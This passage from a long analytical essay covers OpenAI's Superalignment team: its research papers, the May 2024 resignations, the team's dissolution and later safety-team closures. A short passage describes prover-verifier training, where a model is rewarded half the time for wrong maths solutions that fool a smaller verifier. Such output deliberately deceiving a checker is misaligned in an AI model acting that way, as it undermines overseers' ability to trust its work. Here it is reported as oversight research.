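One of the papers was about using sparse autoencoders to study the inside of GPT-4. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those lists from a small number of active units, called latents, out of a very large pool. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a concept people can recognise. This could eventually help them look for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings, as the team's founding plan proposed.

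In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's internal activations. Large autoencoders tend to waste capacity because many latents stop activating during training. With countermeasures, this happened to only 7% of latents in the researchers' largest autoencoder, compared with as many as 90% in tests without them. The autoencoder still missed much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

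Sutskever is also an author on this paper, but this does not show that he worked on it after the crisis, because researchers can earn authorship for early contributions.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper on code reviews, dealt with the team's original problem of human supervision. The researchers paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe them. Contractors then rated AI-written criticisms of the code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a model, CriticGPT, to write better ones.

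On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless" and had people recheck the answers in which it reported a fault. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person checked "flawless" answers without the model's help, they found such a problem in 6% of them. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and most of the code in the tests was short.

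In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, published in July, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's reasoning easier to check. They found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions hard for people to follow. They then trained it against a much smaller model, the verifier, which judged whether each solution was correct. Half the time the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and half the time for wrong solutions that fooled it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

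As this training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the model's honest attempts. However, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They also needed problems with known answers to train both models, and nobody will have such answers for many of the questions people might ask a superintelligence.

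### How much the papers reveal about the shortage

The December paper is mainly evidence of what the team could do before the crisis. The researchers could hardly have run experiments on 22 language datasets, chess and ChatGPT's preference data in the 27 days between Altman's firing and the paper's publication, especially since OpenAI's staff spent several of those days trying to get him back. They must have had access to GPT-4 and a fair amount of compute by the autumn, even though the team was already getting far less than the pledged 20%.

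McAleese and colleagues collected data for the code-review paper over several months, and they cite web pages they consulted on 8 April 2024, when the team still existed. They probably did much of the work during the winter and spring, when, according to Leike, the team was struggling for compute. So the shortage did not stop the team from training models in the GPT-4 family.

However, this project may have been unusually easy to support. The researchers started from the same base model as ChatGPT and used contractors from the group that helped train it. Better code reviews could also improve OpenAI's products. An executive might have approved such a project while refusing one that needed its own large training run and had no commercial use.

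McAleese and colleagues left out some experiments because of the cost. The best test of CriticGPT would have been to train one chatbot with its help and another without it, then compare the code they wrote. The researchers called this expensive and assumed instead that finding more bugs would lead to a better chatbot. They also ruled out separate training runs to find the best balance between missed bugs and false alarms as "prohibitively expensive". Both experiments would have needed a lot of contractors' time as well as compute, so executives' refusals may not have been the reason.

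Kahn did not report which of the team's more ambitious ideas the shortage held back, and the other accounts of refused requests don't name a blocked project either. The team may have lost important research that is unknown outside OpenAI, or it may mostly have had to run smaller and slower versions of its experiments.

Burns and colleagues had said they planned to do much more testing of how well their weak-to-strong results held up under different assumptions. None of the three later papers continued those experiments, and none lists Burns, Izmailov or Aschenbrenner as an author. A lack of compute could explain this, as could the loss of Izmailov and Aschenbrenner.

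## The resignations and dissolution of May 2024

When OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on Monday 13 May 2024, Leike was still running the Superalignment team and Sutskever was chief scientist in name. By Friday both had left, and OpenAI had confirmed that the team would no longer exist as a separate group.

### When Sutskever and Leike resigned

OpenAI announced on Tuesday 14 May that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. In his message to staff, which OpenAI (2024) published that day, Altman did not mention Leike or say what would happen to the Superalignment team.

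Leike then posted "I resigned" on Twitter. WIRED put the post hours after Sutskever's announcement, while Kahn wrote that Leike announced his resignation on Friday, two days after Sutskever left. Kahn's date is wrong, because Hetzner (2024) had already quoted the post and dated it to Tuesday in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, which came out on Wednesday morning.

Kahn probably mistook Leike's explanation of his resignation for the announcement. Leike announced his resignation on Tuesday 14 May and published a long thread about his reasons on Friday 17 May. He wrote in the thread that the previous day had been his last at OpenAI, and Editor & Publisher also gives Thursday as his last day.

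He may have told OpenAI earlier than Tuesday. Before Leike's thread appeared, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, said that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, would apparently take over Superalignment. If that was right, OpenAI had a successor ready almost at once and had either not yet decided to close the team or not yet told anyone.

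The forum's readers also wondered about the date, which was three days short of six months after the vote to fire Altman. Some guessed that Sutskever had been serving six months' notice. Others thought he had waited for the launch of GPT-4o, or that OpenAI had timed the launch to distract from the resignations. Nobody offered evidence for any of this. One reader pointed out that Sutskever was on the winning side on 17 November and so was unlikely to have given notice that day.

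Sutskever's exit probably prompted Leike's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* cites an anonymous person familiar with the situation, who said it was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company. The two men led the same team and resigned on the same day, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What Leike complained about

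According to The Verge, Leike posted his thread on Friday morning, after WIRED had reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. The full text is in thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus*. Much of the thread is warm. Leike thanked his colleagues, listed the team's research and promised more soon, which came out in June and July. He said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this work.

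He made four complaints, and they cover different periods.

| Complaint | Period Leike gave | Whom it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| He disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities | "for quite some time", until a breaking point | Leike and the executives |
| OpenAI put too little effort into preparing for its next generations of models | The present | The whole company |
| His team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute | "the past few months" | The Superalignment team |
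| Safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the past years" | The whole company |

Only the complaint about compute clearly dates from after the crisis. In mid-May, "the past few months" could reach back to November, though it usually means a shorter time. Leike also wrote that the research was getting "harder and harder", which suggests a gradual decline. He did not claim that the team had been well supplied before.

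His remark about shiny products was nearly the same complaint he had made to the old directors after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, when he told them that OpenAI put products first and safety third. By his own account, then, the problem with the company's priorities predated both the crisis and the Superalignment team.

Leike's complaint about preparing for new models also went beyond his team's budget. He wanted more work on security, monitoring, confidentiality, the effects of AI on society, and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave). Other teams at OpenAI were responsible for much of this work, so he could still have had most of these objections even if his team had received the full 20% of compute.

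Leike's thread does not mention the crisis or the 20% pledge, and it does not name Altman, Sutskever or the old board. thezvi summarises Leike as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its compute commitments, but Leike wrote only that his team had sometimes been short of compute. Other people made the claim that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

Leike's silence about the November crisis could mean that he thought it mattered little. He may also have been cautious, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose their equity for criticizing the company. But caution did not stop him from accusing OpenAI of having neglected safety for years. He may have preferred to argue about priorities because a complaint about Altman would have sounded like a continuation of the boardroom fight.

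He ended by telling OpenAI's employees to act with the "gravitas" their work required, and said he believed they could change the company's culture. Some of them had already said publicly that they were sorry to lose him. Carroll Wainwright, an OpenAI researcher whom Hetzner quotes, wrote that nobody had pushed harder "to make AGI safe and beneficial".

### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever, by contrast, praised OpenAI in his goodbye on Tuesday, calling its progress "nothing short of miraculous". He wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and would give details later. He did not mention Leike or the Superalignment team.

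Altman and Brockman were just as friendly. Altman called Sutskever a dear friend and one of the greatest minds of their generation. Brockman recalled that Sutskever had officiated at his civil wedding.

Hetzner took the farewell as a sign that Sutskever was not leaving over safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* says that both Sutskever and Leike left after complaining about safety, which is true of Leike, but Sutskever's announcement contained no complaint.

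Sutskever's politeness when he left is weak evidence of what he thought of Altman. The memo he sent the directors months earlier is hard to reconcile with confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely under Altman, and he did not retract its main criticism in later testimony. He also had good reasons to leave on friendly terms, since he held a very valuable stake in OpenAI and was about to start something new.

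### The reply by Altman and Brockman

In a short reply to Leike's thread, Altman said he was very sad to see him go, agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and promised a longer response. He and Brockman published it on 18 May, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported.

They began by writing that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities and had called for international governance of AGI before that was popular. They said it had also put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour afterwards. They also pointed to the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing catastrophic risks from its models, and said that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model".

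They expected people to use systems that combine several models with tools and take actions on a user's behalf. They said that making these systems safe would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". They accepted that this work might delay releases but did not say what result would lead them to delay one.

Kahn read the reply as a plan to emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical ways of making later, more powerful models safe, and Neowin read it similarly. The text gives this reading some support. Altman and Brockman wrote that they could not imagine every future scenario, so they needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and that "empirical understanding" could help guide them.

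But Altman and Brockman did not reject long-term research. In their reply, they promised safety research "targeting different timescales" and named scalable oversight as a hard problem that still needed solving. Scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided, was a central part of the Superalignment team's work. The team was also more empirical than Kahn's contrast suggests, since its best-known paper consisted mostly of experiments on existing models. Leike could have agreed with Altman and Brockman that experiments were valuable but disagreed about how much compute to spend on those that would matter only for much stronger models.

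They wrote nothing on that point. They did not dispute that the team had struggled for compute, and they did not mention the 20% pledge or the decision to dissolve the team. thezvi found no new information in the statement. He also quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who was not worried about extinction from AI but still wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI was not dangerous after all, or that the team had the wrong approach or bad management. Lee also wanted to know whether the team's resources would go to some new effort. The reply answered none of these questions.

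### What happened to the team's staff

OpenAI told Bloomberg that, to help meet its safety goals, it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone team. Bloomberg described this as effectively dissolving the team. According to Kahn, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

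Both descriptions can be accurate. The researchers kept their jobs, and OpenAI did not announce an end to alignment research, but the researchers no longer had a group with its own leader and goal. OpenAI budgeted compute by team, so the Superalignment budget presumably disappeared too, and anyone continuing the old experiments would have needed compute from another group's budget.

Cyprus Mail (2024), citing CNBC, reported that some team members moved to other groups. Neither Bloomberg nor Kahn named those groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the research continued.

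There was a reasonable case for integration. Researchers who work alongside the people training new models can test their ideas earlier and may have more influence on how the company builds its products. Their work also depends less on one leader's relationship with the executives, a dependence that had been a serious weakness of the Superalignment team. A project such as CriticGPT, which could improve the code ChatGPT writes, would probably do well under this arrangement.

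Research on supervising systems far smarter than people would probably do worse after OpenAI dissolved the team. This research had no product to improve and no near deadline, and the team had existed to protect it from more urgent demands. Once the team's members joined groups with other goals, the research had to compete with those demands every quarter.

Schulman became the scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work. He was an established researcher on large language models and, as a co-founder, may have had more standing with the executives than Leike did. But he took over responsibility for the subject, not a full-time team like the one Leike had led.

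The dissolution also left the 20% pledge without an obvious recipient. OpenAI had not named the team in the pledge, so the pledge could in principle still apply after the team was dissolved. OpenAI did not mention any plan for it in its comments to Bloomberg.

OpenAI later broke up other teams in a similar way. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit humanity. It later disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Preparedness had worked on the near-term testing that Altman and Brockman emphasised in their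 reply, so doing that work did not protect a team from being dissolved either.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, two weeks after the resignations, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. At the same time, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, meaning its next attempt to build the most capable model it could.

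Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five employees joined them: Pachocki; Schulman, whose title was now head of alignment science; Mądry, who led Preparedness; Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems; and Matt Knight, the security chief.

OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee when he became a director.

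The committee had 90 days, until 26 August, to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safeguards. It would then give its recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted. The committee could not block a release by itself.

Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. He was helping to judge safety practices for which he was responsible as chief executive, and five of the committee's other eight original members were employees who worked under him. Two of them, Mądry and Pachocki, had resigned when the board fired Altman in November. However, D'Angelo had voted to fire him, and three of the four directors who led the committee did not work at OpenAI and could outvote him.

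The committee's job was to review how OpenAI handled safety, so it did not replace the Superalignment team, which had tried to invent alignment methods. Schulman was the only committee member whose title covered alignment research.

### Where Leike and Sutskever went

Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, at the end of May 2024 to continue his work on superintelligence alignment.

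Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which was most likely the personal project he had mentioned in his farewell. He had depended on other executives at OpenAI for the team's compute. Running his own company let him decide how much to spend on safety, but he first had to raise the money for the computers.

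## Whether the crisis caused the team's end

The Superalignment team ended in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI then broke up the team instead of giving it a new full-time leader. The crisis clearly influenced Sutskever, who had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing. Its influence on Leike and on OpenAI is harder to judge, and at least four explanations are plausible.

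### The team lost its protector

Kahn's sources thought the team needed someone with influence among the executives, and that Sutskever had been that person until he voted against Altman. In a harsher version of this account, the executives also came to see the whole team as disloyal. Either version explains the team's end only if Sutskever had been getting the team something before November that Leike could not get afterwards, and if losing it helped drive Leike out.

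The best evidence that the crisis caused the team's end is that five of the six sources remembered access to compute getting worse afterward. Aschenbrenner's account of a company lawyer asking about the team's loyalty supports a harsher version of the claim. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account was secondhand, but if the calls took place, Altman and Brockman, who would soon be running the company again, were describing the vote to staff as a plot. Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman who also worked at the company.

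The main difficulty with blaming the crisis is that the team was already far short of the pledged compute while Sutskever still had his influence. OpenAI also passed up an easy chance to close the team in December 2023, when it gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, and replaced his division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. This account comes from a weak source, techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which reposts a news item from The Verge. If it is right, OpenAI was still presenting Superalignment as one of its three safety groups a month after the crisis. That counts against the idea that executives wanted to punish the team, and Sutskever's loss of influence is a better explanation.

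### Commercial pressure would have ended it anyway

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave OpenAI a mass-market product. After that, chips used for long-term research could instead have served customers or trained the next commercial model. The Superalignment team made no product, so it might eventually have lost chips to commercial work even without the board crisis.

Leike had complained in the spring of 2023, before the team existed, that products came first, and Campbell testified to a similar shift over several years. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's view that safety staff were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

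The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that researchers like Sutskever and Leike would resign only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. OpenAI had the best models and immense resources, he wrote, so it was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk. He considered the possibility that alignment research had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected it because both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

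Salib is convincing about obsolescence, but the main step in his argument is weaker. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning and could continue the same research there, and Sutskever had a personal reason to leave regardless of OpenAI's safety policy. Their resignations show that OpenAI had become worse for them than the alternatives, which is a weaker conclusion than Salib's.

Commercial pressure also explains a slow decline better than a sudden end. OpenAI created the team seven months after releasing ChatGPT, when the pressure already existed. The team used only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, so OpenAI could have kept it as a sign of good intentions. The crisis may have made the pressure harder to resist, since it removed two directors who had been willing to overrule Altman.

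### OpenAI came to prefer safety work on current models

OpenAI's leaders may have decided that safety researchers do better work alongside the people who build models than in a separate group. The company gave roughly this reason when it dissolved the team, and Altman and Brockman stressed testing and feedback in their reply to Leike.

Multiple AI safety experts outside the company also told The Information that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". If so, the crisis would have worsened an existing weakness, since colleagues who already saw the team as outsiders now had a reason to distrust one of its leaders. The Information added that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

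Kokotajlo partly supported OpenAI's version. He told Goldman that some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, which is probably true because he had no reason to flatter the company. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three prominent AI researchers, thought that the safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. So OpenAI's executives could also have sincerely changed their minds about how urgent the team's work was, although Altman and Brockman did not say that they had.

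This explanation looks at least partly like one that OpenAI came up with after the team's leaders had left. The company announced the integration only after both had resigned, and nobody has reported an earlier plan for it. Four months later, OpenAI created another separate group, the Mission Alignment team. Schulman, who had taken over alignment under the new arrangement, left for Anthropic in August 2024.

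### Altman's conduct led to both

The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and some safety researchers also stopped believing him. Perhaps his conduct caused both the crisis and the team's decline, in which case the team could have declined just as quickly without the board's vote.

This explanation has the most support from sworn testimony. Murati testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. The 20% pledge fits this pattern if Altman approved it without intending to provide the chips.

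Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Altman defended his honesty on the stand. Even if his critics are right about his character, they did not connect it to the team's compute in their reported testimony. Murati and McGrew handled the team's requests. Murati, one of the harshest witnesses about Altman's honesty, helped turn the team down and told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. Altman's conduct may explain the researchers' loss of trust much better than it explains their shortage of chips.

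### Comparing the explanations with events

The explanations overlap, but each would lead one to expect a somewhat different history.

| Explanation | Timing of the team's trouble | Other safety teams | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost protector, suspected disloyalty | A sharp change after November 2023 | Teams whose leaders backed Altman do better | Fewer closures once the dispute is over |
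| Commercial pressure | A gradual decline that starts before November | Teams that help to release products survive | More closures as the business grows |
| Preference for work on current models | A change when OpenAI reorganises its research | Preparedness and Safety Systems survive | Separate teams merge into model development |
| Altman's conduct | Trouble before November | Other teams also complain of broken promises | Distrust continues while he is in charge |

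The evidence suggests that the team's decline began before the crisis and sped up after it. The compute shortage fits this, and so does Kokotajlo's account of his decision to leave. He told Goldman that his concerns about OpenAI's culture predated the crisis and that he had already started to consider leaving. He said the removal of three directors whom he saw as focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Kokotajlo worked on governance and had no access to what happened behind the scenes, but he is a named source describing his own decision.

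Only three of about 25 Superalignment researchers left in the six months after the crisis, counting Izmailov, who had moved to other work, and OpenAI fired two of the three. More left after Leike and Sutskever resigned, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. If Altman's return alone had made the company intolerable, more of the team would probably have left that winter, so the crisis seems to have affected most of them through their leaders.

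Preparedness and Safety Systems survived those six months, and Mądry and Weng still led them at the end of May 2024. Mądry had resigned in support of Altman, so his team's survival could have been a reward for loyalty. But Weng was not among those reported to have resigned with him, and her team survived too. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI needed both teams to release models. That fits commercial pressure and a preference for current models equally well, because either would have spared both teams. No account gives the teams' budgets, so it is unclear whether they were also short of compute.

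### Safety teams that closed later

OpenAI later closed other safety teams when there was no fight on its board. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned on 23 October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. Brundage thought neither was ready, but wrote that OpenAI's leaders would not find this view controversial, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI reassigned his team and said it fully supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere.

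Brundage seems to have left on much better terms than Sutskever, yet his team also ended. Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs inside the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. Altman announced the team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the same day Murati announced she was leaving, according to Platformer. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported its closure on 12 February 2026. Achiam had left the company by August.

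These closures help explain why OpenAI did not replace Leike. When the leader of AGI Readiness left, OpenAI broke up the team, and it did the same to Mission Alignment when it gave Achiam a new title. But it kept teams closer to its products when their leaders left. Weng left in November 2024, according to another forum post, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, but Safety Systems continued and Johannes Heidecke later led it. He left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Preparedness also had later leaders. OpenAI was apparently more willing to find new heads for teams it needed in order to release models than for teams that worked on more distant questions.

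This comparison is limited because AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment both closed after Altman had survived the attempt to remove him in November 2023. Kokotajlo said it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then. If the crisis removed a restraint on them, it could have contributed to every later closure. The two cases show that OpenAI would close a safety team whose leader had not voted against Altman, but not what it would have done without the crisis.

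Willner's division comes closest to being an example from before the crisis. He stepped down in July 2023, and OpenAI eventually divided safety among three teams instead of replacing him. The case is only partly comparable, because OpenAI made the change public in December, after the crisis, and Safety Systems presumably took over much of the division's everyday work.

Preparedness is a harder case because OpenAI denies closing the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that separate leaders, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. The Financial Times and OpenAI describe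 a similar division of the work but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company gave a very similar reason for breaking up the Superalignment team two years earlier. TNW also gave an independent argument for the change: staff can send a central risk team warnings that nobody acts on, while analysts who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner.

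But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company closed Sora, its video app. Commercial pressure and a sincere preference for integration may both have contributed, and the public record does not show how much each mattered. OpenAI was still acting on catastrophic risk, however. In August, it slowed the development of its next model after finding dangerous hacking abilities. Salib's 2024 conclusion was too broad, at least as a description of the company two years later.

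OpenAI kept merging and closing safety teams long after Sutskever left, so the loss of one protector cannot explain those changes. Commercial pressure and integration fit them better. His departure is still a good explanation for why the Superalignment team's trouble became acute when it did.

### How far the sources can be trusted

The best kind of evidence is sworn testimony, but most of it is about the firing and very little concerns the Superalignment team's budget.

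| Kind of evidence | What it covers best | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Why the directors fired Altman | The lawyers had other questions to settle |
| Named public statements | Why particular people left | Some speakers had fallen out with OpenAI or joined competitors |
| Anonymous accounts | The team's compute and daily work | Outsiders cannot question the sources |
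| OpenAI's statements | Dates, appointments and formal structure | The company has an interest in how its motives look |

The judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited what the trial could cover. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News. So the lawyers had little reason to ask how often executives refused the team's requests, and the jury's verdict does not establish why the team ended. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, as reported in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

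Nearly every witness had something at stake. Altman was defending himself, and McCauley her vote to fire him. Murati had founded a competing AI company, and anything she said about the team's compute would also have been about her own decisions. Sutskever had both a competing company and a large stake in OpenAI. Musk owned a rival company, xAI, and his lawyers called Campbell because her evidence helped him.

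Testimony under oath can also be wrong. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had already disbanded it in May of that year. She or the reporter must have confused the dates. The mistake does not affect what she said about her own team, AGI Readiness, but it makes her a poor source for when other teams ended.

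Kokotajlo is harder to accuse of speaking for money than most of the named witnesses. According to The Decoder, he said that refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. His account is good evidence of why he left and of the mood among safety staff, but weaker evidence of what the executives intended. Leike knew more about the team than almost anyone. He wrote his public thread shortly before joining a competitor, which is some reason to discount his criticism. But he had made much the same complaint to the directors a year earlier, when he had no known plans to leave.

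The anonymous sources deserve more weight on compute than their anonymity might suggest, because Kahn's sources and the four people who spoke to The New Yorker agree that the team received far less than 20%, and OpenAI has not published a figure that contradicts them. These sources are less reliable about the executives' reasons. OpenAI's own statements are useful for dates and job titles, but the company's 2026 argument over the word "disbanded" shows that they may reveal little about whether a team still does its old work.

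There is strong evidence that the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute before the crisis, and moderate evidence that the shortage worsened afterwards. Nobody has produced good evidence that an executive refused the team compute because of Sutskever's vote.

### If Altman had stayed, or had not come back

The Superalignment team would probably have lasted longer if the directors had never fired Altman. Sutskever would have kept his board seat and continued working at the office, and he might have won the team some extra compute. Leike would have had an ally among the executives and one less reason to resign in May 2024.

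Even without the crisis, the Superalignment team probably would not have lasted until July 2027 with the promised fifth of OpenAI's compute. By November 2023, Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, so their working relationship was unlikely to last, and Leike already objected to the company's priorities. Competition with products for resources would also have grown. Sutskever or Leike would probably have left eventually, and OpenAI's later record suggests that it might then have broken up the team.

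It is harder to predict what would have happened if the directors had refused to take Altman back. Most of the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, which also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. The Superalignment team could have been left at a company that supported its aims but had few engineers and no new models to study. A merger with Anthropic, which Leike and Schulman both joined within a year of the crisis, might have preserved more of the research.

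If employees had accepted the firing, the team would have been better off, but it might still have received only a small part of the compute that OpenAI had promised. Sutskever would have remained a director, and Murati, as interim chief executive, would have had no reason to hold his vote against him, so the team might have kept both its leaders. But according to Farrow and Marantz, Murati considered the 20% commitment unrealistic from the start.
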